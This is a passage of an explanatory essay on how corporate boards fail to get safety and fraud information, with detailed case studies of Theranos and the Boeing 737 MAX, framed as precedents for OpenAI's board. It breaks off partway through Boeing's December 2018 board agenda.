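# Board information failures at Theranos, Boeing and other firms as precedents for OpenAI

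## How a board learns what is happening inside a company

A board of directors is the small group of people with final authority over a corporation. They hire the chief executive, set the chief executive's pay, approve the biggest decisions and can fire the chief executive when things go badly. Managers run the company from day to day, and the directors' job is mostly to watch them.

Directors at Theranos (a blood-testing start-up), Boeing, General Motors and the bank Wells Fargo each presided over a dangerous product or a fraudulent practice while people lower in the company knew something was wrong. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has directors with the same basic job of oversight, and its products change within weeks. Whether the older cases are a guide to OpenAI depends largely on how information gets from the people who have it to the people who could act on it.

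### What directors do, and why most are outsiders

Many large American companies incorporate in Delaware, so Delaware's law shapes what their directors must do. Under the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*, the board either manages the company's business and affairs or directs the people who manage them. The state's own guide, Delaware Corporate Law's *The Delaware Way*, lists two duties that come with the job. Loyalty means putting the company's interests ahead of one's own, and care means, roughly, being reasonably informed before deciding. (Delaware courts also recognise a duty of oversight, which is about making a good-faith effort to keep watch at all.)

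Directors work part-time. Boards usually meet eight to twelve times a year, according to *Closing the Information Gap* (Davis 2019). *Informational Autonomy in the Boardroom* (Sharpe 2013) cites a 2007 survey that found the average director spent sixteen hours a month on a board, including reading and travel. That is about 190 hours a year, which a full-time manager works in five weeks.

Directors tend to be senior people with long careers. Of those who joined the boards of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, in 2026, 54% were retired and 37% were current or former chief executives, according to Spencer Stuart's *2026 S&P 500 New Director Snapshot* (2026). Directors on S&P 500 boards earn an average of $336,352 a year, most of it in shares, according to Anderson, Thornton and Daum's *2025 U.S. Board Index* (2025).

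The case for outside directors is that an executive who sits on the board has to judge their own boss. *Board 3.0* (2019), an essay that argues for a new kind of board, traces the present kind to a 1976 book by the legal scholar Mel Eisenberg. Under the older model, directors advised management, and one who disagreed would resign rather than act. Eisenberg wanted part-time independent directors, who are not executives and have no significant business tie to the company, to monitor management.

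Eisenberg's idea prevailed. Independent directors rose from about 20% of large American boards in 1950 to 75% in 2005, according to *The Rise of Independent Directors in the United States, 1950-2005* (Gordon, 2007). The New York Stock Exchange's 2003 standards reinforced this shift by calling for a majority of independent directors and regular meetings without management, according to FindLaw's *SEC Expected to Approve Final NYSE Corporate Governance Listing Standards*. Somebody who worked for the company within the past three years doesn't count as independent, the law firm Perkins Coie explains.

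None of this binds a company whose shares don't trade on an exchange. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes how venture capital firms commonly insist on seats on a start-up's board to protect their money. Founders hold other seats, and according to LegalTech News, one or two independent directors eventually join them.

### Why nearly everything they know comes from managers

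In Sharpe's account of how a decision reaches the board, managers notice a problem or an opportunity, analyse it and pick a response before directors see it. Directors usually see it as a proposal to approve, which managers then carry out. A director who missed the early steps can't tell which facts the managers left out, or which problems nobody noticed. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Boards Can Be Better* uses the term "information asymmetry" for this gap between the information managers have and what they show the board. The gap can affect even a former insider. Howard Schultz stepped down as chief executive of Starbucks in 2000 but stayed on as chairman, and later admitted that he had missed the company's strategic mistakes, saying "I should have known more."

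Davis points out that the typical board also has no permanent staff to investigate for it and relies on the company secretary or the general counsel (the company's chief lawyer), who works for management. A few companies have tried other arrangements, including BP, which expanded its board's own secretariat after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. Davis concedes that such staff cost money, may cause friction with managers and could end up depending on them anyway.

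Then there is the reading. Shapira, Eckstein and Shillo (2026), in *Board Overload*, cite a study in which a director of a large company receives about 600 pages before a meeting and spends three to four hours on them, or roughly twenty seconds a page. In the same study, 42% of directors said that managers' briefing notes were not up-front enough about bad news. (The study comes from Board Intelligence, a firm that sells software for board papers, so some discount is in order.)

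The law lets directors rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers, as long as that reliance is reasonable. H2O's *DGCL § 141(e) Reliance*, part of an open legal casebook, notes that directors can't be expected to verify every detail.

Sharpe concludes that the push for independent boards has made directors more dependent on the chief executive, because outsiders know less to begin with. That seems right, but insiders wouldn't necessarily make better watchdogs, because although they know more, they also have more reason to keep quiet.

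### The channels into the boardroom

Most of what directors hear comes through seven channels. Managers have a hand in nearly all of them.

- Reports from the chief executive, including the papers that arrive before each meeting. Managers write these and decide what goes in. Sharpe describes the chief executive as the board's dominant and often only source.
- Board committees. Large listed companies must have three, for audit, governance and pay, as Shapira and colleagues explain, and some add others. Directors run the committees, but mostly on papers that managers prepare. Product safety is not the main business of any of the three.
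- Internal audit, meaning employees who check whether the company follows its own rules. The New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to have it. Control is mixed: the auditors usually report to the audit committee, but they are on the company's payroll and work among the people they check.
- Outside auditors, an accounting firm that examines the financial statements. The audit committee oversees them, which weakens management's grip. Sharpe warns, though, that chief executives screen or influence many of the outside experts on whom boards rely. And an accounting firm looks at the books, which may be in perfect order while the product is dangerous.
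- Complaint lines. The exchange rules in NYSE (2026) oblige the audit committee to give employees a confidential, anonymous way to raise concerns, and the federal rule behind them is about accounting and auditing. Many companies take other complaints on the same line, but then managers often sort them and choose which ones go up.
- Regulators. Managers don't control what an inspector finds. They do usually receive the inspector's letter, and then describe it to the board.
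- The press, which managers don't control either. They can deny a story, and directors will probably hear the denial from them.

Sources of information that managers cannot block, such as inspectors and reporters, tend to be slow. They often learn of a problem only after customers have the product.

### Four ways the flow can fail

A hypothetical company makes an electric kettle with a thermostat that sometimes sticks, so the kettle boils dry and catches fire. People in the test laboratory have seen this happen. There are four ways the directors can fail to learn of the fault, or learn of it and fail to deal with it.

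The company has no board-level reporting system for safety, meaning a standing arrangement (a committee, a schedule, required reports) that brings safety risks to directors without their having to ask. The board has committees for the accounts and for pay, but safety is on nobody's agenda. The laboratory has thirty burnt kettles on a shelf and a spreadsheet describing them. Nobody has lied or hidden anything, but no rule requires anyone to send the spreadsheet beyond the head of engineering.

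Sometimes a reporting channel exists, but nobody reports the problem through it. Suppose the kettle company does have a safety committee, which reviews every fault that staff mark as a hazard. The technician who opens the returned kettles marks them "cosmetic, scorched base", because the hazard form needs three signatures and most customers complained about the stain. The committee meets on schedule but has no faults to review. This is a failure of escalation, where escalation means passing a problem up to people with authority to act on it, either because a rule requires it or because someone judges it necessary.

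A report can reach the board but understate the problem. Suppose engineers write that thirty kettles have caught fire and that more will. Their manager shortens this to "thirty overheating events". The directors then see a slide that accurately shows thirty events in two million kettles, next to a green traffic light.

A board can receive a report and still not act on it. Suppose the directors of a kettle company read their engineers' full memo about kettles catching fire. The chief executive tells them that the spring model will have a better thermostat. The directors thank the engineers and move to the next item without asking how many of the old kettles are still in people's kitchens.

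Sharpe sorts boards' information problems a little differently, into access, accuracy and assimilation (whether directors have the time and knowledge to take in what they receive). Sharpe's real-world example of an assimilation problem is Tyco, an industrial conglomerate. In 2001 its directors knew of a programme of loans to executives, but they didn't look into the terms or whether the chief executive, Dennis Kozlowski, had repaid his loans.

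In Sharpe's scheme, access would cover both the spreadsheet that had no route to the board and the technician's wrong code. It helps to separate the two because they need different remedies. A new safety committee would have given the spreadsheet a route to the board but would not have fixed the code.

New committees also take up directors' shared attention, which Shapira and colleagues argue is a board's scarcest resource and has not grown with its duties. At the twenty-four largest S&P 500 companies, they counted about 38 board and committee meetings a year in 2015 and about 35 in 2023. They argue that each channel a company adds to keep directors informed makes them slightly more likely to skim a report or fail to follow it up, and that regulators should consider asking less of boards. This argument is persuasive for a board that already has many reporting duties, but much less so for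 one that receives no regular information about whether the company's main product is safe.

### OpenAI's two boards

A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI's business, OpenAI Group PBC, and each has its own board. In an October 2025 restructuring, the Group became a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a stated public purpose along with profit. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held only 26% of the Group's shares after the restructuring (Microsoft held roughly 27%), but it alone appoints the Group's directors and can replace them at any time. The two boards have mostly the same members, including Sam Altman, the chief executive. In July 2026 the Foundation added the bank executives David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards. In September it announced that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, would join its own board and sit with the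 Group's only as a non-voting observer. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which can stop a model's release, is a committee of the Foundation's board.

An earlier OpenAI board dismissed Altman in November 2023 for not being "consistently candid" with it (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*). He returned within days.

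## Theranos: eminent directors who did not ask

In 2008 the directors of Theranos, a start-up in Palo Alto, California, decided to replace its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, as chief executive, but changed their minds before the meeting ended. OpenAI's board later also removed its chief executive and then took him back. Holmes ran Theranos for another ten years, and for much of that time she answered to a far more famous board. Its members believed in a blood-testing machine that the company's own laboratory hardly used.

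### What the machine could do

Holmes founded Theranos in 2003, at nineteen, after dropping out of Stanford University. She wanted to run laboratory tests on a few drops of blood from a fingertip instead of tubes from a vein. By 2013 she was telling investors that the company's own analyser, a box about the size of a desktop computer, could run the full range of ordinary tests faster, more cheaply and more accurately than existing laboratories. The pharmacy chain Walgreens began offering Theranos tests that September. Investors put in more than $700 million between late 2013 and 2015, at a valuation that reached $9 billion.

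Most of the machines Theranos used for testing came from other manufacturers. According to the SEC (2018), the federal securities regulator that later sued Holmes, Theranos offered more than 200 tests and never ran more than 12 of them on its own device, an older model that could do one kind of chemistry on one sample at a time. The newer model, the miniLab, never tested a patient's blood in the company's clinical laboratory. Theranos ran another 50 or 60 tests on commercial analysers that its engineers had altered to accept finger-prick samples. It ran the remaining hundred or so on standard laboratory equipment or sent the samples to outside laboratories.

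Many careful people believed Theranos's claims. The journalist Roger Parloff wrote an admiring Fortune cover story which said that the company offered 200 tests without a syringe. In *How Theranos Misled Me*, Parloff (2015) took back that claim and called it "a whopping false statement".

### The board that nearly replaced Holmes

John Carreyrou, the Wall Street Journal reporter who exposed the company in 2015, describes the 2008 episode in his book *Bad Blood* (2018). The board was small then, mostly investors and businessmen, and its chairman was Donald Lucas, a venture capitalist. Todd Surdey, who ran sales and marketing, and Michael Esquivel, the general counsel, had come to doubt the revenue forecasts that Holmes was giving the directors. They took their doubts to Tom Brodeen, a director, and Lucas called an emergency meeting.

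Holmes waited outside the room while four directors agreed that she was too inexperienced to be chief executive and that Brodeen should fill in until they found a permanent replacement. Then they called her in and told her. Over about two hours she talked them out of it, admitting faults as a manager and promising to be more open. Within weeks she had fired Surdey and Esquivel.

This escalation very nearly worked. Two people with relevant knowledge bypassed the chief executive and warned a director, and the board met and reached a decision. It probably helped that the complaint was about revenue, which investors know how to judge. But the directors then left Holmes free to fire the people who had warned them, and any employee who heard about it could conclude that warning the board was likely to get them fired.

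Avie Tevanian, another early director, had led the software team behind Apple's Mac OS X. He pressed Holmes with his concerns, but according to Good Morning America, she ignored them, and Lucas then delivered a request that he resign.

### The board that Shultz built

In July 2011 Holmes was introduced to George Shultz, a former Secretary of State, Treasury and Labor who was then 90 and a fellow at Stanford's Hoover Institution, a think tank. They had scheduled ten minutes but talked for two and a half hours, according to *A singular board at Theranos* (Parloff, 2014). Shultz joined the board that month. He said that her "purity of motivation" had struck him, and Holmes said that they had met at least once a week since.

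Nearly all the other outside directors came to the company through Shultz. By October 2015 the board had twelve members. The last column below covers a reshuffle that month, which made most of them advisers.

| Director | Background | After the reshuffle |
|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth Holmes | Founder, chief executive and chairman | Director |
| Ramesh "Sunny" Balwani | Theranos's president and chief operating officer | Director until May 2016 |
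| George Shultz | Former Secretary of State | Adviser |
| Henry Kissinger | Former Secretary of State | Adviser |
| William Perry | Former Secretary of Defense | Adviser |
| Sam Nunn | Former senator | Adviser |
| William Frist | Former senator and heart-transplant surgeon | Adviser |
| William Foege | Epidemiologist, former head of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention | Adviser, then director again from May 2016 |
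| Gary Roughead | Retired admiral | Adviser |
| James Mattis | Retired Marine Corps general | Director until December 2016 |
| Richard Kovacevich | Former chief executive of Wells Fargo | Left the board, then director again from May 2016 |
| Riley Bechtel | Former chief executive of the construction firm Bechtel | Director until December 2016 |

On the day of the Journal's first article, Reingold (2015) noted in *Theranos' board* that the board had no sitting chief executive of another company and nobody with formal accounting or auditing expertise. The six members with no medical or technology experience had an average age of 80.

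Holmes told Parloff that she had wanted the help of great strategists. It was reasonable to want such advisers, but the modern case for outside directors is that they monitor management. Mattis asked Holmes why she wanted him, since he had no medical background, and she said he could help build elite teams. As a private company, Theranos was exempt from the listing rules on independent directors.

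### Ninety-nine per cent of the votes

By late 2013 Theranos had about $30 million left, enough for a few months. Raising more meant issuing new shares, which would shrink Holmes's stake. In early 2014, according to the SEC, she persuaded the board and the shareholders, who had a few days to consider the proposal, to create a new class of stock with 100 votes per share that only she would hold.

Suppose a company has 100 shares. The founder owns 51, which carry 100 votes each, and the other 49 carry one vote each. The founder then has 5,100 of the 5,149 votes, or just over 99%. Holmes ended up in roughly this position, with a little more than half the shares and over 99% of the votes.

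The directors could still legally dismiss Holmes as chief executive, but under Delaware law, whoever holds a majority of the votes can usually remove directors with or without cause. She could have replaced the whole board and had the new one reinstate her. After early 2014, a repeat of the 2008 meeting would have posed almost no threat to her. According to Carreyrou, Shultz later testified that the directors never took votes because Holmes was going to do what she wanted anyway.

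A director who objected could still try to persuade Holmes, resign, or go to a regulator. Resigning would have had more effect at Theranos than at most companies, because the directors' names helped make it look respectable. If Shultz or Kissinger had resigned during the 2014 fundraising, investors would surely have wanted to know why.

The directors also helped weaken their own position. A new class of common stock generally requires a change to the company's charter, which a Delaware board must approve before shareholders vote on it. The directors could have asked for something in return, such as an independent check of the laboratory, which had by then been testing Walgreens customers' blood for months. Nothing in the SEC's account suggests that they did. Refusing might have been hard, though. The SEC describes Holmes as trying to "retain" control, so she probably already had the votes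 to punish them.

### What the directors said under oath

In 2017 an investment fund was suing Theranos over $96 million it had invested, and the fund's lawyers took depositions, which are sworn testimony given outside court. A Delaware court unsealed excerpts from 22 of them that May, Bloomberg reported. The Wall Street Journal had already reported that Theranos ran most of its tests on other companies' machines, and the lawyers wanted to know what the directors had done about it.

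Shultz had assumed that the technology worked as Holmes described it. "I didn't probe into it," he testified. "It didn't occur to me."

Roughead knew that Theranos sometimes used other companies' analysers, but he learned only from the press how extensively it did so. He testified that even then he did not go to Holmes and "ask her directly" whether her own system worked.

A Theranos spokeswoman called the excerpts "a misleading version of the record". They are only excerpts, but it is hard to think of context that would change the meaning of either answer. Both men were directors when employees' and regulators' concerns became public, according to KFF Health News' *Former Theranos Directors Did Not Follow Up On Public Allegations*, a digest of the Journal's report on the depositions.

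Mattis testified at Holmes's criminal trial in September 2021. He had met her in 2011, when he was still a serving general, and wanted her machine for battlefield medicine. O'Brien and Iyengar report in *Former Defense Secretary James Mattis invested $85,000 in Theranos* that he had asked for a test in which the military would run the Theranos device next to its existing equipment and compare the results. "I wanted to know it worked," he said. The test had not happened when he retired in 2013, but he joined the board anyway and invested $85,000 of his own money.

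At his first board meeting Mattis saw an 89-page slide presentation. One slide, headed "Validation of Theranos", had a quotation from Johns Hopkins Medicine calling the technology "novel and sound". Mattis had wanted data from a comparison when he was a customer, but as a director he accepted the slide and took comfort that respected outsiders were vouching for the technology. He believed that the company had 2,000 tests available and ran them on its own machine. "I took as good faith that what we were being told was accurate," he testified.

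Mattis also had an early hint of trouble. Fortune reported in December 2016 that a regulatory expert in the Defense Department had contacted the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about Theranos in 2012, and that Holmes had asked Mattis to help get the information "corrected". He forwarded the exchange to military officials and complained that, a year into the effort, the device was "not yet deployed". Holmes later told several investors that the military was using it on the battlefield. Mattis would have had good reason to doubt that claim if he had heard it.

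### Tyler Shultz's warning

George Shultz's grandson Tyler worked in the Theranos laboratory and came to distrust how the company checked the accuracy of its tests. According to Carreyrou, Tyler emailed Holmes about it in April 2014, received a withering reply from Balwani, and resigned. He then told his grandfather what he had seen. Erika Cheung, a laboratory worker who quit at about the same time, backed him up.

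Shultz believed Holmes. In 2015, when the company began to suspect Tyler of talking to the Journal, he went to his grandfather's house to discuss it and found that two company lawyers were waiting upstairs.

Tyler's warning was a red flag, meaning a sign of trouble that reached a director and called for a response. It was about as strong as such warnings get, because Tyler had first-hand knowledge, Shultz had known him since he was born, and a colleague could confirm what he said. As far as Carreyrou's account shows, the warning went no further than Shultz. He could have passed it on to Frist or Foege, the two physicians on the board, and asked one of them to spend an afternoon in the laboratory.

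Raising the alarm would have been awkward for Shultz, because he had brought in most of the other directors and would have had to tell his friends that he had led them into something bad. The other directors would have had to doubt Shultz in order to doubt Holmes. None of them testified to feeling this way in the published excerpts, but a board recruited largely through one person who believed in Holmes seems badly placed to notice that he was wrong about her.

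### What was hidden, and what a question would have found

Holmes and Balwani worked hard to deceive people. The SEC's separate complaint against Balwani (2018) alleged that he had laboratory staff use code names for other manufacturers' analysers so that colleagues elsewhere in the company wouldn't know about them. Before the Walgreens launch, Holmes led the chain's executives past rows of miniLabs that had been put in a room of the clinical laboratory for show. Employees took the visitors' blood in a room full of Theranos devices, then ran some of the samples on altered commercial machines elsewhere. A director on a tour would presumably have been shown the same things.

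Asking Holmes outright might not have helped Roughead either. The general counsel of Safeway, a supermarket chain that had also signed up to offer the tests, asked about a rumour that the analysers had problems. Holmes and Balwani assured the lawyer that the analysers had none, and that the device could run 90% of the tests doctors usually order.

So the useful questions were ones that somebody other than Holmes could answer, or that called for a document. Several were available.

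- *Which machine runs each test?* A list of the tests on the menu, with the analyser beside each, would have exposed the problem on one sheet of paper. Anyone who worked in the laboratory could have checked it.
- *What is the FDA telling us?* In late 2013 and throughout 2014 FDA officials met Holmes and wrote to the company, stating that its analyser and tests needed clearance or approval. Holmes was telling investors that she was applying voluntarily.
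- *Who is in charge of the laboratory?* When federal inspectors arrived in Newark, California, in late 2015, the laboratory's director was a dermatologist working part-time, according to Parloff (2016), in *Theranos Resignation Is a Major Bid for Atonement*. Another of the company's laboratory directors later testified that Theranos had more laboratory problems than anywhere else he had worked, as reported in ABC7 News' *Court denies ex-Theranos CEO Elizabeth Holmes' petition*.
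- *What did we earn last year?* Investors saw a projection of more than $100 million for 2014. Actual revenue was a little over $100,000. Theranos gave the real figure to an outside firm that was valuing its common stock, and the boards of private companies normally rely on that sort of valuation when they grant stock options.

On at least one point, a director didn't even need to ask. In June 2014 Holmes told a member of the board that she was thinking of ending the arrangement with Safeway. That autumn she was still telling investors that Theranos would open in more than 100 Safeway stores in January. (The SEC doesn't name the director, and he may never have learned what the investors were hearing.)

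The laboratory staff were the obvious people for directors to ask. Cheung testified that "we were constantly hiding things from all sorts of people", including regulators and visitors who came for demonstrations. Former employees described a workplace full of secrecy and fear, so a director who just walked in and asked questions might have learned nothing. But Cheung eventually wrote to federal regulators, Tyler Shultz went to his grandfather, and others talked to Carreyrou. Some of them would probably have talked to a director who offered a private conversation.

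### A smaller board, and then some experts

The Journal published its first article on October 15, 2015. Two weeks later Theranos announced that it had cut its board from twelve members to five: Holmes, Balwani, Bechtel, Mattis and a newcomer, David Boies. Most of the others moved to a "board of counselors", which advised the company but had no authority over it. Theranos also set up a four-person medical advisory board, Kokalitcheva (2015) reported in *Theranos restructures board amid questions about its technology*.

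Of the five directors, Holmes and Balwani were executives, and Boies had a large business tie to the company as its outside lawyer. That left Bechtel and Mattis as the only plausible independent directors when Theranos most needed some. By late 2015 Holmes and Balwani were also the only members of the board's executive committee, a group that typically acts for a board between meetings.

Theranos dated the change to July, well before the bad press. That is hard to reconcile with its spokesperson's statement to Reingold, on the day of the Journal's article, that the board "includes" a former head of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and a nationally recognised physician. These are evidently Foege and Frist, who by the company's later account had stopped being directors three months earlier.

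According to Kokalitcheva, Holmes said that the change only made official how Theranos had worked for years. She meant this as reassurance, but taken literally, it means that Shultz, Kissinger and the rest had been advisers all along.

Experts with real authority joined the board later, in May 2016, when Balwani left. Theranos brought back Foege and Kovacevich and added Fabrizio Bonanni, who had once run quality and compliance at the drug company Amgen. Bonanni had perhaps the most relevant experience of anyone who served on the board. By then inspectors had found that the Newark laboratory posed "immediate jeopardy to patient health and safety". That summer federal regulators barred Holmes from running a laboratory for at least two years, and Theranos closed its laboratories that year. Bonanni arrived too late to show whether a director like him would have caught the problem in 2013.

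### Would more doctors have helped?

The usual explanation for this is that the board was full of statesmen and generals who knew nothing about medicine. MedCity News drew that conclusion from the unsealed depositions and added that the company's managers had made no effort to educate the directors.

Lack of expertise explains only part of the failure, because Frist was a heart-transplant surgeon and Foege had run the country's main public health agency. Channing Robertson, a Stanford engineering professor who had sat on the board, still believed in the company when he gave a deposition, according to ABC7 News (2019). These directors may have had the wrong kind of expertise, since a surgeon orders blood tests but doesn't run the laboratory, and a specialist in laboratory medicine would have asked sharper questions about accuracy. But directors didn't need medical training to understand the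 most damaging fact about Theranos, which was that it mostly used other companies' machines. Roughead, a retired admiral, understood part of this.

The 2008 board does not fit this explanation well either. Its members, except perhaps Robertson, did not have much medical knowledge, yet they came within a couple of hours of replacing Holmes.

Deception explains more, including why the directors' beliefs were wrong and why a polite question to Holmes would probably have failed. But it doesn't explain what they did with the true information they had. Roughead knew about the commercial analysers, Shultz had his grandson's account, and Mattis knew that nobody had run his side-by-side test before he joined. After October 2015, all of them could read the allegations in a newspaper.

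Founder control is harder to weigh, because it could have influenced directors without their noticing. Directors have less reason to investigate if nothing they find will change what the chief executive does. Shultz's testimony about the missing votes fits this explanation. "It didn't occur to me" fits it less well, because it doesn't sound like someone who wanted to object but saw no point. Holmes had enough votes that a director who discovered the truth in 2014 could not have removed her without her consent, and the fraud would probably have ended only if that director had gone outside the company.

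Deference seems the best remaining explanation of why the directors did not ask. They admired Holmes, trusted Shultz, who had vouched for her, and had joined to help. The main weakness of this explanation is that it relies heavily on three men's memories, and two of them were speaking after the collapse, in a lawsuit over it. A director in that position may prefer to look trusting than to admit he knew. Even so, a more suspicious board with the same powers might have achieved only a few resignations, since Holmes won over the 2008 directors despite their suspicions.

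### The SEC case and the criminal convictions

The SEC charged Theranos, Holmes and Balwani with fraud in March 2018 but did not charge any of the outside directors. Theranos and Holmes settled without admitting or denying the allegations. According to the SEC's *Theranos, CEO Holmes, and Former President Balwani Charged With Massive Fraud* (2018), Holmes paid a $500,000 penalty, returned 18.9 million shares and accepted a ten-year ban from serving as an officer or director of a public company. She also had to convert her special shares into ordinary ones, which ended her voting control. Balwani fought the SEC's case in court.

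Prosecutors also brought criminal charges, and separate juries convicted Holmes and Balwani of fraud. Holmes was sentenced to 135 months and Balwani to 155, according to CBS News' *Appeals court upholds convictions of Theranos founder Elizabeth Holmes*. In February 2025 a federal appeals court upheld the convictions, the sentences and an order to repay $452 million (Judge Jacqueline Nguyen, *USA v. Holmes*, 2025). The court later refused to rehear Holmes's appeal, and it reaffirmed the result when it amended its opinion that December.

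The Supreme Court then declined to hear Balwani's appeal, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Hear Ex-Theranos Exec's Conviction Challenge*. Holmes asked the Trump administration in January 2026 to shorten her sentence, according to ABC News' *Elizabeth Holmes asks Trump administration to commute her prison sentence* (2026). In September 2026, she was still due to move from prison to a halfway house in Texas on August 23, 2027, according to WPXI's *Theranos founder Elizabeth Holmes will transfer to halfway house in 2027* (2026).

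## Boeing before and between the 737 MAX crashes: no route for safety information

Boeing's directors had nearly everything that the Theranos board lacked. The company sold aircraft that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified. Almost all the directors came from outside management, no founder held most of the votes, and the board could dismiss the chief executive, which it did in December 2019. By then two new Boeing 737 MAX airliners had crashed within five months, killing 346 people. Before the first crash, nobody seems to have told the board about the software that caused it, and the directors had no regular way of receiving safety information.

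### The software and the two crashes

In 2011 Boeing chose to refit its 737 with larger, more efficient engines instead of designing a new aircraft, because Airbus was already selling a fuel-efficient competitor. The engines had to sit differently on the wings, which tended to make the nose tilt up too far. To correct this, Boeing added flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved part of the tail to push the nose back down without any command from the pilots.

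MCAS relied on only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, small vanes outside the fuselage that measure how steeply the aircraft meets the oncoming air. In the original design, MCAS acted only when both this angle and the G-force on the aircraft were high. Boeing dropped the G-force condition during flight tests in 2016 so that MCAS would work at low speeds. After that, one broken vane could trigger MCAS repeatedly. Pilots' manuals did not explain MCAS.

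On October 29, 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 left Jakarta with a faulty sensor. MCAS pushed the nose down more than twenty times as the pilots tried to counter it, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea thirteen minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. The same malfunction had occurred on the aircraft's previous flight, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). An off-duty pilot in the cockpit saved that flight by telling the crew to cut the electrical power to the tail, but the captain left this out of the maintenance log.

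Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on March 10, 2019, six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa. A false sensor reading had triggered MCAS four times. All 157 people on board died.

### Where the evidence comes from

The House committee's Democratic staff investigated for eighteen months, collected about 600,000 pages of records and held two dozen formal interviews. Their report presents the findings of only one party's staff.

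The fullest account of Boeing's boardroom comes from a derivative suit, which shareholders bring on the company's behalf, in this case mainly against its own directors. *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2021) is a Delaware judge's ruling on whether the suit could go ahead. At that stage a judge accepts properly detailed allegations as true, so much of the ruling recounts the shareholders' version of events.

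The shareholders had already obtained more than 44,000 documents from Boeing, however, and Zurn quotes many of them. The wording of an email or agenda is therefore solid evidence, but claims about what directors never discussed are weaker. Weinstein, Epstein and Lucas point out in *Boeing*, a law-firm memorandum, that the court concluded nobody had discussed safety where the minutes did not mention it. That may be a sensible rule for an early ruling, but it could understate how much the directors discussed safety, especially since Boeing had blacked out some of the papers.

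### Five committees, none of them for aircraft safety

In August 2011 the board approved the 737 MAX. According to the complaint, three people who were present said that no director asked how larger engines would affect safety. Directors asked about engine options, staffing, the schedule and the penalties in customers' contracts. They then gave James McNerney, then chief executive, full authority over the final design without having to return to the board.

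From 2011 until August 2019, the board had five standing committees, for audit, finance, compensation, special programs, and governance and nominations. The complaint alleges that none of their charters mentioned aircraft safety. A director who retired in 2011 said that the board "doesn't have any tools to oversee" aircraft safety. The shareholders listed six of Boeing's U.S. airline customers that had board-level safety oversight, including Southwest, Delta and United.

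The audit committee was the natural place to discuss safety, since it dealt with risk in general. It also oversaw an annual exercise called Enterprise Risk Visibility, in which every business unit reported its main risks and the largest ones went up to the board. An engineer's concern about a sensor could in principle have reached the board this way. According to the complaint, however, the risks reported to the board were mostly about production and money, and the audit committee never mentioned safety in connection with the 737 MAX between the plane's development and its grounding. In December 2018, weeks after the Lion Air crash, the chief compliance officer's update to the committee still did not list product safety among the year's compliance risks.

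"Safety" in board papers often meant workplace safety, as in the slides about "Go4Zero", a programme to reduce injuries in Boeing's factories. A director could therefore have sat through a safety update and learned nothing about whether the aircraft were safe to fly. Dennis Muilenburg, who became chief executive in 2015, also sent the board a monthly business summary with a "competitor dashboard", which dealt mainly with deliveries, production rates and cash.

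A safety committee might not have caught the problem with MCAS before the first crash. The complaint alleges that Boeing's analysts had found that an MCAS failure could be catastrophic if a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond. But they assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds, so they rated a dangerous outcome as almost inconceivable. Boeing had also classed MCAS as not "safety-critical". A committee that reviewed only the hazards that engineers rated highest would probably never have seen it. Directors would have had to ask which low ratings depended on an untested assumption, which part-time directors don't often do.

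### Where employees' complaints stopped

Boeing had an internal process for safety concerns, the Safety Review Board, which was separate from the board of directors. Middle managers ran it, including the chief pilot and several senior engineers, and according to the complaint, it had no way of reporting to directors. No board committee reviewed whistleblowers' complaints about product safety either.

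Safety warnings also changed as they moved up, even below board level. In July 2018 the department that tested new aircraft wrote to executives about "considerable pressure" over production schedules. It warned that safety margins were shrinking as the average experience of its senior production pilots fell. According to the complaint, the employee relations director forwarded the letter to Boeing's chief engineer but described it as mainly a request for more pay and benefits.

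### The first month after Lion Air

Most directors presumably learned of the Lion Air crash from the news. Muilenburg, who was both chairman and chief executive, first wrote to them about it on November 5, a week after the crash. Boeing's lawyer later attributed the delay to the crash having happened overseas and in the water. Muilenburg's half-page email passed on the Indonesian investigator's statement that the airspeed indicator had been damaged on the aircraft's last four flights. It concluded, "We believe the 737 MAX fleet is safe," and did not mention MCAS.

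The next day, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin about what false sensor data could do, also without naming MCAS. The day after that, the FAA declared an "unsafe condition" in an emergency directive and ordered changes to the flight manual. Muilenburg wrote to the finance chief, Greg Smith, that they had to be careful the manual didn't become "a compliance item that restricts near-term deliveries". The FAA also estimated that, without a software fix, MCAS would cause a fatal crash every two to three years on average. Boeing's own assessment matched that estimate, according to the complaint, but none of the messages to directors that Zurn describes included it.

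On November 12 the Wall Street Journal reported that Boeing had not told airlines or pilots about MCAS. The next day Arthur Collins, a director, forwarded a news summary to Muilenburg and wrote that he was sure Muilenburg would brief the board. David Calhoun, the lead director (the senior outsider on the board), advised Muilenburg to contact the other directors. Muilenburg then sent a memo in which he called the article "categorically false" and blamed the Lion Air crew.

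Zurn describes the board in these weeks as passively receiving updates that Muilenburg sent at his own discretion. That is slightly unfair to Collins and Calhoun, who did prod him, though only for his own account, and the newspaper had just contradicted him. Kenneth Duberstein, a lobbyist who had been lead director until that April, wrote to Muilenburg about the coverage: "Press is terrible. Very tough." The documents show no director asking for further written information about MCAS, the sensor or Boeing's dealings with the FAA.

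### An optional call and a crowded agenda

On November 21 Muilenburg invited the directors to a telephone briefing that Friday, the day after Thanksgiving. He told them to consider it "optional", since many would have plans with family and friends. The call was the first time the board had convened since the crash, and nobody kept minutes.

In its talking points for the call, management explained MCAS, acknowledged that false sensor data had "contributed to the mishap", and described a coming software change as a "further safety enhancement". It also maintained that existing procedures already told pilots what to do, and covered customers' orders and Boeing's share price. The shareholders' lawyers objected that the document was only a draft and that nobody had shown that anyone read it out. If Muilenburg and his colleagues did follow it, the directors who joined the call heard about the software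 twenty-five days after the crash, and heard an urgent repair described as an enhancement.

The board next met on December 16 and 17. Over the two days its agenda allotted:

- five minutes to eight "watch items", one of which was the supply and factory trouble delaying MAX deliveries;
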